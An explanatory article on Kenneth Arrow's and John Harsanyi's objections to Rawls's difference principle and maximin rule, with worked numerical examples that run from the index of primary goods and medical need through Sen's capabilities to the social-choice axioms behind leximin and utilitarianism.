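# Arrow's and Harsanyi's objections to Rawls's maximin principle

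## What did Rawls propose, and what did Arrow and Harsanyi object to?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the Harvard philosopher John Rawls proposed the difference principle, a rule of distributive justice that permits inequalities of income, wealth and power only where they bring the greatest benefit to the people who have least. It was part of a systematic alternative to utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Rawls had borrowed some of his tools from economics, and economists responded. Kenneth Arrow, who had shared the 1972 Nobel prize in economics, doubted that anyone could have the knowledge the principle requires. John Harsanyi, a game theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the reasoning behind it irrational and its consequences morally unacceptable.

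### The original position and the two principles

Rawls imagines that the members of a society have to agree, once and for all, on the principles that will govern its main institutions. They are rational, and each wants to do well for themselves. But they deliberate behind a *veil of ignorance*, so nobody knows their own class, income or talents, or even what they will want out of life. They do know general facts, such as how economies work and what motivates people. Rawls calls this situation the *original position*, and counts a society as just if its institutions follow the principles that people would choose there.

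The choosers' ignorance of their own positions makes the agreement fair. Someone who knows he is rich has a reason to argue against taxing the rich. Without that knowledge, he has to ask how the tax would look to him from any position in society, so even a selfish chooser ends up considering everyone.

According to Rawls, people in the original position would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone else can have as well. These liberties include the vote, free speech, liberty of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged (the difference principle) and attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

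These requirements come in a strict order: liberty, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle. No economic gain makes up for a loss of basic liberty, at least once a society can make the liberties effective. A government could not, for example, take the vote away from poor citizens and compensate them with higher wages. Economic efficiency and the total sum of advantages rank below all three requirements. Rawls means the principles only for the *basic structure*, the major institutions that shape people's prospects in life. He explicitly excludes the case of someone sharing particular goods among needy people they know.

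Rawls's two principles are based on a simpler idea, which he calls the general conception of justice. It covers liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and whatever supports people's self-respect. These goods, he writes, "are to be distributed equally unless an unequal distribution" of some or all of them "is to everyone's advantage". In his review, *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) misquotes the last word as "disadvantage", which would mean that Rawls allows inequality exactly when it hurts everybody. This is plainly a slip, since Arrow's own paraphrase just before the quotation is correct.

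"Everyone's advantage" is still too vague to pick out one society, because many unequal arrangements would leave everybody better off than they would be under strict equality. Rawls chooses among them by judging each from the position of the least advantaged, for example unskilled workers. He measures that position in *primary goods*, things such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth that are useful whatever a person's aims.

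Suppose that equal pay would give an unskilled worker and an entrepreneur 10 each. A moderate pay gap would encourage investment and training, and give the worker 14 and the entrepreneur 30. A wider gap would give them 12 and 60. Under the difference principle, the moderate gap is better than both equal pay and the wider gap because it gives the worker the most, even though the wider gap produces a much higher total (72 against 44).

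Rawls gives a tie-breaking version, the "lexical difference principle", for cases where a change at the top makes no difference to the worst-off. Later writers usually call it *leximin*. It first compares the worst-off; if they do equally well, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on upwards. Between a society with the shares (14, 20, 30) and one with (14, 22, 25), leximin ranks the second higher, because the lowest groups tie and the middle group has 22 instead of 20. The top group's loss of 5 does not count. Rawls thought that such ties would seldom matter and normally used the simpler form.

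### Two different things called "maximin"

The *maximin rule* is about something else: how one person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. It tells the chooser to look at the worst possible outcome of each option and take the option whose worst outcome is best. (The name is short for the maximum of the minima.) Arrow traces it as a theory of rational decision to the statistician Abraham Wald. Rawls illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars, to which the last column here adds the worst result of each decision:

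| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The chooser does not know which circumstance holds. The maximin rule picks decision 3, which guarantees a gain of at least 500 dollars.

If the three circumstances are equally likely, decision 3 also has the highest expected gain, about 633 dollars against 433 for either alternative. The maximin rule's peculiarity appears when one circumstance is much more likely than the others. If circumstance 3 has a probability of 80 percent and the others 10 percent each, the expected gain is 1,110 dollars from decision 2 and only 750 from decision 3. The maximin rule still selects decision 3, because it does not depend on probabilities. Rawls agrees that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices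 under uncertainty", but he claims that the original position is an unusual situation in which such caution makes sense.

The maximin rule ranks the options of one person who faces several possible outcomes, while the difference principle ranks societies in which many people have actual shares. A person can accept either one without accepting the other. A cautious investor may follow the maximin rule with her savings and have no opinion about justice, and someone who takes risks in private life may still favour the worst-off out of fairness.

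The original position connects the moral principle with the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. People in it do not know who they will be, and if they apply the rule, they will judge each society by its worst position. Rawls says his principles are the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign him his place. He adds that the people in the original position do not believe in any such enemy, and he speaks of an analogy with the rule. Three years later, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) separated the two further. He called the moral principle and the rule for choice "two very different things" and set out to give reasons for the principle that did not depend on the rule.

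Arrow, Harsanyi and Rawls use "maximin" in different senses. Arrow calls the difference principle "the maximin principle" and sometimes "the maximin rule". Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, uses "the maximin principle" for the rule of choice and "difference principle" for the moral one, until his postscript, where "maximin principle" covers both. Rawls added to the confusion in 1974 by calling the difference principle a "maximin equity criterion". When one of the three attacks or defends "maximin", he may therefore be discussing personal prudence or social justice, and readers have to judge from the context. Rawls's 1971 terms, "maximin rule" and "difference principle", are the clearest.

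### Utility, and a choice between two societies

Both critics argue in terms of *utility*, the economist's number for how well a situation satisfies a person's preferences. How much this number means is disputed. *Ordinal* utility shows only the order of preference. If someone prefers wine to beer and beer to water, the numbers 100, 2 and 1 describe her tastes as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. Arrow leans towards the view that utility is only ordinal. He argues that a person's choices are the only evidence of their utility, and that choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal an order but no quantities.

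With *cardinal* utility, differences are also meaningful, as they are on a thermometer, so one gain can be larger than another. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to derive such a scale from choices between gambles. If the drinker is indifferent between a certain beer and a coin toss for wine or water, beer lies halfway between wine and water on her scale. Harsanyi takes these *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities* to express how important different things are to a person and builds his ethics on them.

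That ethics is *average utilitarianism*, which holds that the best arrangement is the one with the highest average utility. Classical utilitarianism uses total utility instead. For a fixed population, the two always rank arrangements the same way, because the average is the total divided by the number of people. They can rank arrangements differently when the choice affects how many people there will be.

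A utilitarian and a follower of Rawls would judge the following small case differently. Two people can live in society X or society Y, and we assume that their utilities are cardinal and on a common scale.

| | Worse-off person | Better-off person | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society X | 4 | 100 | 104 | 52 | 4 |
| Society Y | 5 | 6 | 11 | 5.5 | 5 |

A utilitarian chooses X because its total utility is 104, compared with 11 for Y. If we apply the difference principle to these utilities, Y is better because its worse-off person has 5 rather than 4. Y gives the worse-off person one more unit than X does and the better-off person 94 fewer. To many people that looks like a terrible bargain. But the person who has 4 in X might fairly object that someone else's 100 is no comfort to them.

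The example favours the critics because it counts utility, whereas Rawls counts primary goods, and because it assumes that a society could face such a choice. Rawls considered a similar objection, in which a billion dollars for the well-off depends on a penny for the poor, and replied that his principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities.

The example also shows why a utilitarian needs utilities that do more than rank outcomes. If the numbers are only ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, the better-off person's 100 could be replaced with 6.5, since that still puts X above Y in that person's ranking. The sums would then be 10.5 for X and 11 for Y, which reverses the utilitarian verdict although nobody's preferences have changed.

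### The order of events and the two charges

The idea of choosing a society without knowing one's place in it is older than Rawls's book. The economist William Vickrey used it in 1945, in a paper on measuring utility by people's reactions to risk. Hardly anyone noticed, and Arrow admits that he read the paper and missed the point. Harsanyi published his version in 1953 and 1955. Vickrey and Harsanyi both took the idea to support utilitarianism. Rawls first presented his own version in a 1957 article, "Justice as Fairness", expanded it in 1958, and developed it fully in his 1971 book. Arrow's review came out on 10 May 1973. Harsanyi wrote his paper that same month, but it was not published until June 1975. By then Rawls had replied to some of Harsanyi's criticisms in his short paper of May 1974, and Harsanyi answered him in a postscript.

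Arrow is much more sympathetic to Rawls than Harsanyi is. He fully shares Rawls's view that people's talents are a common asset and don't in themselves entitle them to a larger income. His first objection is that applying the difference principle requires saying that one person is worse off than another, and it is hard to see what this means if utility only represents how each person ranks their own options. His second objection is that, in practice, the difference principle and maximizing total utility will recommend much the same policies, and if the world were such that they really differed, the difference principle would have unacceptable consequences.

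Harsanyi accepts the original position, and points out that he had used the idea, though not the name, before Rawls did. But he rejects Rawls's account of how people would choose in it. He argues that judging every option by its worst outcome would forbid ordinary acts such as crossing a street. He thinks a rational person would instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the society with the highest expected utility, which leads to average utilitarianism. He also objects to the difference principle because it gives the smallest interest of the worst-off person absolute priority over the greatest interests of everybody else, even in deciding which of two patients should get a life-saving drug.

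These objections need separate answers. Harsanyi presents the difference principle as what people in the original position would choose by following the maximin rule, so on his account, refuting the rule would remove the principle's support. If Rawls can give reasons for the principle that don't depend on the rule, as he said in 1974 that he would, the principle may survive the street example. The patients example would still stand, because it concerns what the principle requires, however the principle is justified.

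## How can we tell who is worst off?

To apply the difference principle, we must first identify the least advantaged. In the part of his review that he calls central, Arrow asks what a statement like "A is worse off than B" means and what could count as evidence for it. He had been asking utilitarians this kind of question since 1951. In *Ordinal Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1987) credits him with bringing into moral theory an "ordinalist revolution" that had already led economists to talk about preference orderings instead of degrees of happiness.

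### From one person's choices to a comparison of two

Arrow starts from the ordinal view of utility. An economist can predict everything a shopper buys from the order of her preferences alone. No one can therefore infer from her purchases how large her utility is, and Arrow concludes that its size has no meaning. He traces this view to the economists Vilfredo Pareto and Irving Fisher, and says it had become fairly orthodox over the previous thirty years.

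Comparing two people is harder still. Suppose Ann's utility is 1 on a low income and 2 on a high one, while Ben's is 5 and 6. Ann is then worse off than Ben whatever they earn. If we add 10 to both of Ann's numbers, she still prefers the high income and makes the same choices, but she now ranks as better off than Ben. If choices are the only evidence, the ranking depends only on how the economist assigns the numbers.

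Choices between gambles give more information, as Arrow acknowledges later in his review. They can show that one of Ann's gains is twice as large for her as another. But the zero point and unit of her scale remain arbitrary, so we can still add 10 to all her numbers without misrepresenting her preferences. The problem of comparing people therefore remains even if Arrow is wrong about measuring one person's utility.

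The argument depends on a strict view of evidence. We ordinarily judge that one person is worse off than another from their faces, their complaints and what we know about pain and hunger, and few of us look at what they buy. Arrow asks for the operational meaning of such judgements, that is, for some observation that would settle a disagreement about them. He doesn't claim that the judgements are false.

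He concedes that Rawls's theory requires less information than utilitarianism does, a point that economists later made precise. A utilitarian deciding whether to move $100 from Ben to Ann has to know whether her gain is larger than his loss, while a follower of the difference principle only has to know that Ann is worse off. But Rawls's theory still requires some comparison between people.

Arrow also sees a parallel between utilitarianism and Rawls's theory, in that both can let one person's unusual capacity for enjoyment determine what everybody else gets. If people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same money, utilitarians have to shift wealth towards those who enjoy it most. The difference principle, applied to satisfaction, has the opposite fault of favouring those who enjoy things least. Someone whose psychological or physical limitations prevent him from taking much pleasure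 in anything may well be the worst-off person in society. He then becomes what Arrow calls "the touchstone of distribution policy", although extra income does little for him. Suppose that $10,000 would raise his utility from 1 to 1.1, or another person's from 5 to 20. The utilitarian gives the money to the second person and the Rawlsian to the first.

Utilitarians usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that everyone has the same utility function, so that equal incomes bring equal satisfaction. Rawls criticises this assumption, but Arrow thinks Rawls ends up with a similar one.

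### The index of primary goods

Rawls measures how well off people are by their primary goods rather than their satisfaction. Since these goods are useful to anyone, whatever they want from life, he can apply the same list to everybody. Where people have different amounts of several goods, he combines the amounts into a single number, an index. His principles give priority to equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, which everyone in a just society has, so the index only has to cover the goods that can differ: positions of power and responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. In the simplest version it covers only income and wealth, and a statistical office could identify the worst-off from tax records.

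Arrow tests Rawls's index on two people with the same income. One is satisfied with water and soy flour, while the other is desperate without plovers' eggs and "pre-phylloxera clarets", Bordeaux wines from before an insect pest ruined the French vineyards in the nineteenth century. The index ranks them as equally well off. Many readers will think this is right, and Arrow admits that the example may seem facetious. His next example is about a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. If he and a healthy neighbour both earn $10,000, he has $6,000 left for everything else, but the index still ranks them as equally well off. The entry on Arrow in Mandle and Reidy's *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* (2015) extends the point to chronic illness and includes it among the earliest "and still most fundamental" criticisms of Rawls's book.

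The obvious remedy is to add health to the list of primary goods, but then somebody has to decide how much money makes up for how much illness. A carpenter who works with sharp tools and an accountant might well disagree about whether a haemophiliac with $11,000 is better off than a healthy person with $8,000. In Arrow's view, the trade-off between health and wealth brings back all the problems of people having different utility functions, which the list was supposed to avoid.

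Health is only one instance of a general difficulty. Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, describes when it arises. If one arrangement provides at least as much of every primary good as another and more of at least one, it is clearly better. If it provides more opportunity but less wealth, or more income but less power, the choice depends on the weights in the index. Two groups with invented scores show how much can turn on them:

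| | Income | Powers of office | Index, equal weights | Index, powers count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 12 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Group Q | 8 | 7 | 15 | 22 |

If the goods are weighted equally, Q is the least advantaged group, and society should arrange its institutions for Q's benefit. If powers count double, P is the least advantaged. Economists call this an index-number problem, and Arrow considers it "in principle as difficult" as comparing people's satisfaction. The natural way to set the weights would be to ask how much people care about each good, but people differ in how much they care. Wolff complains that Rawls glosses over the matter in *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls admits that we have to rely on our intuitive capacities.

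Arrow adds that if a single good such as income were an acceptable measure of how well off people are, utilitarians could use it in their sums too. Rawls's only remaining advantage would be that his principle needs less information.

### Expensive tastes and public standards

Rawls answered Arrow's examples in his 1982 essay *Social Unity and Primary Goods*. He retells the claret case with one person who is content with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He agrees that equal incomes will not satisfy them equally, but denies that this is unfair, because adults have some part in forming their tastes and can revise them. People with modest tastes have presumably adjusted their wishes over the years to the income they could expect. Rawls thinks it would be unfair to give them less now to spare others the results of their own lack of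 foresight or self-discipline.

Rawls says this reply assumes that people can adjust their wants to what they can expect to receive, that there are workable public criteria for comparing their shares, and that citizens accept, at least implicitly, the theory's ideal of the person as someone who takes responsibility for their own aims. The first assumption is plausible for a wine lover but much less so for Arrow's other example, the person who can hardly enjoy anything, since nobody chooses severe depression or can reason their way out of it. If this person's condition counts as an illness, his case should be grouped with the haemophiliac's.

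Arrow was looking for a measure of well-being, but Rawls wants a public standard for settling what citizens can claim from one another. He thinks people with conflicting ideas of a good life will never agree in practice on how to compare their happiness. He therefore concedes that no usable comparison of satisfaction is available, but denies that justice requires one. Income and legal rights can be publicly observed, so his comparisons have the operational meaning Arrow had asked for. The drawback is that "worst off" now means having the smallest share of the things citizens may claim, rather than having the worst life, and moral judgement determines what those things are.

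In a 1977 paper, Arrow explored another way to give the comparison meaning. We can ask whether it is better to be A, with all of A's abilities, wants and circumstances, or to be B, with all of B's. If everybody answered such questions in the same way, their answers would rank all lives from worst to best. Rawls doubts that they would, and imagines a society in which one group values art, gentleness and the contemplation of nature, another loves risk, rivalry and adventure, and each finds the other's way of life distasteful. He also objects that the method treats people as ready to drop any attachment for a life with a higher score. Arrow was uneasy about the method too. He wrote that reducing a person to a list of qualities is "denying his individuality in a deep sense", and he suspected that this unease had made him reluctant to give up the view that utilities can't be compared.

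### Medical need

In 1982 Rawls sets special medical needs aside as what he calls an initial concession, rather than telling the haemophiliac to adjust his preferences. He assumes that everybody's physical and mental capacities lie within a normal range, because he takes the first problem of justice to concern people who can cooperate in society over a complete life. He suggests that legislators might settle the care owed to people with special medical needs once they know how often illnesses and accidents occur. If that can't be made to work even for ordinary medical needs, he says, the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned.

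*Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls's late summary of his theory, contains a fuller answer. Rawls points out that income and wealth include not only private money but also government services, which can include health care. The index measures what people can expect over a whole life, before anyone knows who will fall ill, so two people can have the same expectations and receive very different amounts of care.

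This helps with Arrow's example. Suppose one person in 10,000 has haemophilia. Treating them all at $4,000 each costs 40 cents a year per person in the population. If everyone is entitled to the treatment, the haemophiliac and his neighbour can have the same income and the same cover, and he no longer has to live on $6,000. But the example doesn't fit perfectly, because Rawls has in mind people who fall below the normal level for a time, through illness or accident, whereas haemophilia is usually inherited and lifelong. People with haemophilia share the general expectation only if we measure it from before birth.

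It is harder to decide how much care to provide. Rawls tells legislators to extend it until further provision would lower the expectations of the least advantaged. He counts care in those expectations at its estimated cost. A dollar spent on care then counts the same as a dollar of income, so this measure cannot show when to stop buying care and start raising incomes. He says that treatment which returns people to normal life is urgent and cosmetic medicine generally is not. Beyond that, legislators have to balance care against education, investment, pensions and defence, and the theory offers them "at best only guidelines". The legislature therefore still has to make Arrow's trade-off between health and wealth. Rawls also says that we plainly have duties to people whose disabilities are too severe for them ever to take a normal part in social cooperation, but he does not know how far his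 theory can be extended to cover them.

From 1981 onwards, the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed leaving health out of the index and connecting it with opportunity. Disease and disability reduce the range of life plans open to a person. If justice requires fair equality of opportunity, society must therefore protect people's normal functioning by meeting their health needs. On this argument, the haemophiliac has a claim to treatment, but the claret lover has no claim to wine because going without it doesn't impair normal functioning. In the *Restatement*, Rawls accepts that medical care helps to secure fair opportunity.

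Daniels grants Arrow's main point, that people in poor health can't turn the same goods into the same quality of life. He also has to broaden Rawls's notion of opportunity, which mainly concerned access to jobs and offices, because illness affects much more of life than that (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Justice and Access to Health Care*, section 3.1, *Health, Opportunity, and Universal Access* (2009)). The broader notion needs its own weights, since someone has to judge whether deafness or chronic pain closes off more opportunities. Societies can't avoid that choice because, as the encyclopedia notes, arguably none can meet every health need.

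Medical care alone would not equalise health either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two long-term studies of British civil servants, none of them poor and all with access to the National Health Service. The higher their grade, the longer and healthier their lives were, and differences in smoking and similar risks did not explain the pattern. If these findings are right, health depends partly on the same social inequalities that the difference principle regulates.

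### Sen's basic capabilities

Six years after Arrow's review, the economist Amartya Sen began a wider criticism with the case of illness and disability. In *Equality of What?* (1979), he considers a disabled person who gets less utility than others from any given income. Utilitarians may give this person a smaller income than others, because the money produces more utility elsewhere. A rule that gives priority to the person with the lowest utility will give them a larger income. The difference principle gives them "neither more nor less" on account of the disability. Rawls had warned in 1975 that hard cases can distract our moral perception by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answers that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

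Sen also argues that the problem affects many people, not just an unlucky few. Needs vary with health, climate, place, working conditions and even body size, since large people need more food and clothing. He accuses Rawls of "fetishism" for looking at the goods people have rather than what those goods do for them.

Going back to utility would not help. Sen imagines that the disabled person is cheerful by temperament, or has learned to expect little, or hopes for a reward in heaven. Such a person may be as satisfied as anyone else, but most of us would still think that they should have help in getting about. Sen concludes that we should look at *basic capabilities*, a person's ability to do certain basic things, such as moving around, being adequately fed and sheltered, and taking part in the life of the community. The choice of measure decides who can claim more than an equal income:

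| | Measured by income | Measured by satisfaction | Measured by basic capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person desperate for claret | No | Yes | No |
| Haemophiliac made unhappy by his illness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contented person who cannot walk | No | No | Yes |

Comparing people's capabilities gives results that match common moral judgements in all three cases, and Sen agrees with Rawls that expensive tastes shouldn't earn anyone a larger income. But Sen admits that weighting capabilities is a serious difficulty, comparable to weighting primary goods. For example, it is unclear whether someone who can walk but is always short of food is worse off than someone who eats well but can't leave the house. He expects people's preferences to agree on part of the ranking and relies on social conventions for the rest, so the weights will differ between cultures. He therefore accepts both of Arrow's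 objections, treating the one about illness as a reason to replace primary goods with capabilities and the one about weights as a problem for capabilities too.

Rawls was fairly receptive to Sen's idea, and wrote in 1982 that it might prove an essential complement to primary goods for special medical needs. In the *Restatement* he argues that his list already takes capabilities into account, because he chose the goods by asking what citizens need to develop a sense of justice and pursue their own idea of a good life. He sees no need to measure differences in ability above the minimum this requires, and no workable way to do it.

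### What can people in the original position know?

Arrow's second question concerns the people who choose the principles. Rawls lets them know general facts about the world but not who they are, yet people disagree about general facts too. Rawls argues that people in this original position would choose religious toleration, because none of them knows which religion he will have. Arrow imagines a Catholic who replies that Catholicism is the true religion, that every sensible person in the original position would know this, and that the salvation of mankind depends on it. It is hard to see how anyone could refute him. A convinced Marxist or believer in free markets could justify suppressing rival opinions in the same way. Arrow himself favours very wide toleration, but he doubts that the original position is enough to support it, since disagreements over values reappear as disagreements over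 facts.

Rawls's 1982 essay contains part of an answer. He assumes there are many conflicting ideas of the good that rational people can hold, and says that the strength of a conviction is no evidence of its truth and gives nobody a claim on others. That would answer a Catholic who appealed to the depth of his faith, but Arrow's Catholic appeals to its truth. To answer him, Rawls has to exclude disputed doctrines from the general facts the parties know. This is a sensible rule for people who want to live together despite their disagreements, but the Catholic can fairly say that it assumes the toleration it was meant to prove.

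Knowledge of other people's motives raises a similar problem. Rawls assumes that the choosers are concerned only with their own interests, and Arrow asks why they should not also feel benevolence or envy. The veil of ignorance prevents them from favouring a particular person, but not from wishing others well in general or disliking it when others do better. Choosers who have these feelings to different degrees will prefer different principles, so they will no longer agree unanimously in the original position. Rawls had already made one exception in 1971, when he gave the choosers ties of affection to their descendants to explain why they would save for future generations. Arrow replied that if family feeling is allowed, there is no evident reason to exclude loyalty to a nation or a tribe. Rawls later dropped the assumption of family affection. In the *Restatement*, the choosers instead adopt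 the savings rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

Arrow ends with a doubt about any universal theory of justice. People learn different things from their different lives, and they can't pass on everything they have learned. Even if they forgot who they were, they could not reason their way back to a position where they all had the same information. He draws on a passage he admires in *A Theory of Justice*, in which Rawls writes that no single life is long enough for more than a fraction of human experience, so people complement one another. Arrow infers that even a parent and child may never agree on what is just in a particular case. He adds that open conflict can be useful because it reveals what people want, much as competition does in a market. It now seems to Arrow that people, to the extent that they are really individual, must be "somewhat mysterious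 and inaccessible to each other", and that some of their conflicts may have no solution every side could accept. He gives no example of such a conflict.

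## What comparisons between people does each rule need?

Arrow had conceded that the difference principle needs less information than utilitarianism, because it only requires us to know who is worse off. In the 1970s several economists and a philosopher worked out exactly what each rule requires. They built on a theorem of Arrow's about rules that make no comparisons between people.

### Arrow's impossibility theorem

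Arrow published the theorem in 1950, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, and expanded it into a book the following year. He was looking for a rule that combines everybody's ranking of some options, which might be candidates, policies or whole societies, into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he set:

- The rule works whatever preferences people turn out to have.
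- It always produces a consistent ranking, with no circles.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

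The rules in Arrow's theorem use only each person's ranking of the options. Rankings alone aren't enough to add up people's gains or identify the worst-off person, so the theorem's rules include neither utilitarianism nor the difference principle.

Sen therefore let rules use utility numbers instead of rankings, and asked which features of the numbers are meaningful. In 1970 he proved that measuring each person's utility on a cardinal scale doesn't remove the impossibility if different people's scales remain unconnected. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) quotes his remark that "Cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". The impossibility remains because the independence condition allows a choice between X and Y to depend only on each person's utility in X and in Y, and those two numbers give only one gain or loss per person. To call Ann's gain large, we would have to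 compare it with her gains from some third option, which the condition excludes, or with Ben's gain, which is on a different scale.

### Rescaling the utilities

Economists express the information a rule needs as an *invariance* condition, which requires the rule to give the same result whenever people's utilities are rescaled without changing the available information. Similarly, 20 °C is warmer than 10 °C on any temperature scale, but it is "twice as warm" only in Celsius, since the Fahrenheit figures are 68 and 50. A rule that depended on this ratio could therefore give different results in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

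We can apply this test to the two societies described at the beginning, where X gives two people 4 and 100, and Y gives them 5 and 6.

| | Utilities in X | Utilities in Y | Sums (X, Y) | Minima (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4, 100 | 5, 6 | 104, 11 | 4, 5 |
| Same order-preserving change for both people | 0, 12 | 10, 11 | 12, 21 | 0, 10 |
| 50 added for the first person only | 54, 100 | 55, 6 | 154, 61 | 54, 6 |

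In the second row, 4 becomes 0, 5 becomes 10, 6 becomes 11 and 100 becomes 12, no matter whose number it is. The four numbers stay in the same order, so who is worse off than whom does not change. Y still has the higher minimum, but it now also has the higher sum, which X had in the first row. A utilitarian who knew only the order could not tell which row to use.

The third row adds 50 to the first person's utilities and leaves the second person's unchanged. This doesn't change anyone's gain or loss from moving between X and Y, so the sum is still 93 higher in X. But the second person's utility of 6 in Y is now the lowest of all, so the minimum is now higher in X. If we know the size of people's gains but not who is better off, we can apply utilitarianism but not the difference principle.

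The difference principle needs *level comparisons* (Ann is worse off than Ben), and utilitarianism needs *unit comparisons* (Ann gains more than Ben loses). D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, define these and several other cases by the rescalings of utility each permits. In the table, *u* stands for a person's utility.

| What we can compare | Permitted rescalings | Rules that pass the test |
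|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | A different increasing function for each person | Only dictatorship, given Arrow's other conditions |
| Levels | The same increasing function for everybody | Difference principle, leximin |
| Units | *a* + *bu*, with the same positive *b* for everybody but a different *a* for each person | Utilitarianism |
| Levels and units | *a* + *bu*, with the same *a* and the same positive *b* for everybody | All three |

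Arrow's concession to Rawls therefore needs qualifying. The difference principle requires knowing who is worse off but not how much people gain, while utilitarianism requires the reverse. Neither kind of knowledge includes the other. For example, a doctor might be confident that a pill relieves Ann's pain more than Ben's without knowing which of them has the better life.

### The equity axiom

Comparing levels makes leximin possible, but it doesn't yet give us a reason to adopt it. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond supplied an argument from axioms. As Bosmans and Ooghe (2013) restate it, leximin is the only criterion that satisfies three of them:

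- *Anonymity*: exchanging people's positions makes no difference.
- *Strong Pareto*: a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody is an improvement.
- *Hammond equity*: if two people disagree about two options, everyone else is indifferent, and one of the two is worse off than the other under both options, that person's preference prevails.

The philosopher Steven Strasnick reached a closely related result independently, in a Harvard dissertation and then in *The Problem of Social Choice* (1976).

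With two people, the proof that the society with the higher minimum ranks first is almost immediate. Anonymity lets us write each society's utilities in order, lowest first. If the society with the higher minimum also has the higher maximum, strong Pareto ranks it first. If it has the lower maximum, as Y does, the equity axiom ranks it first. But helping the worse-off person makes the other worse off only in the second case, and there the axiom simply assumes Rawls's answer, whether the worse-off person gains 1 and the other loses 94 or the worse-off person gains 94 and the other loses 1.

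The theorem does prove something about larger societies. Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), examined how a rule about two people comes to govern everybody. His argument works like this, with invented numbers:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Society B | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Society C | 1 | 20 | 40 |

Between A and B, person 3 is indifferent, and person 1 is worse off than person 2 in both, so the equity axiom favours A. Between B and C, person 2 is indifferent, and the axiom favours B for the same reason. A consistent ranking must then put A above C, although person 1 gains only 2 and the others lose 10 each. If we divide person 1's gain into smaller steps, we can make it outweigh the losses of as many people as we like. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved more generally that, under similar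 conditions, a rule that is equitable between two people in a certain sense is equitable in that sense for the whole society.

Sen doubts that this makes sense in a community of a billion people when one person's interests conflict with everybody else's. He still finds the axiom appealing for two people, particularly if we cannot compare their gains, and he considers it a fault of utilitarianism that it can violate the axiom. If we can compare gains, he thinks there may be a reasonable case for letting a very large loss outweigh a very small gain. His reading of the theorem seems right. Anyone who rejects leximin because it ignores the size of gains has already rejected the equity axiom, at least in cases like X and Y.

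### Two sets of axioms that differ in one place

D'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin without assuming the equity axiom. They keep anonymity, strong Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and add that people who are indifferent between all the options should not influence the result. They allow only level comparisons between people.

In the choice between X and Y, the rule can use only the order of the four numbers: 4, 5, 6, 100. Suppose that in another choice the worse-off person would rise from 4 to 99 and the better-off person would fall from 101 to 100. The four numbers are in the same order as before, so the rule must decide both conflicts the same way. It can't favor the worse-off person when they have a lot to gain but not when they have little.

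The rule also cannot rank X and Y as equally good. Suppose it did. In a third society, the two people's levels are 4.5 and 6, which are ordered relative to the levels in X just as Y's are. The rule would therefore have to rank this society equal to X, and so equal to Y. But Y is better than the third society for the first person and no worse for the second, so ranking them equally contradicts strong Pareto. The rule must therefore always favor the worse-off person in such conflicts or always favor the better-off one.

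Only leximin and its mirror image, *leximax*, satisfy every axiom so far. Leximax compares the best-off people first and uses the second-best-off only to break a tie, so it ranks X higher because 100 is more than 6. Deriving leximin therefore requires a premise that favours the worse-off. D'Aspremont and Gevers add one they call "minimal equity", which states only that the rule is not leximax.

If we replace level comparisons with unit comparisons, the result is utilitarianism. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove this by adapting an argument from the mathematician John Milnor. For example, the societies (3, 9) and (5, 7) have the same sum. Because we can't compare levels, we can subtract a different constant from each person's utilities without changing the ranking. Subtracting 3 from the first person's and 7 from the second's turns the pairs into (0, 2) and (2, 0). These are equally good by anonymity,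 so the original societies are too. By strong Pareto, (3, 10) is better than (3, 9), and therefore better than (5, 7), so the society with the larger sum is better.

After the subtraction, we can no longer tell that the first person was much worse off than the second in (3, 9) but only slightly worse off in (5, 7). D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the invariance condition itself builds in the fact that utilitarianism ignores how utility is distributed. Utilitarianism also satisfies the two extra axioms they used for leximin, so the two rules satisfy the same axioms except for the one specifying which comparisons between people are allowed.

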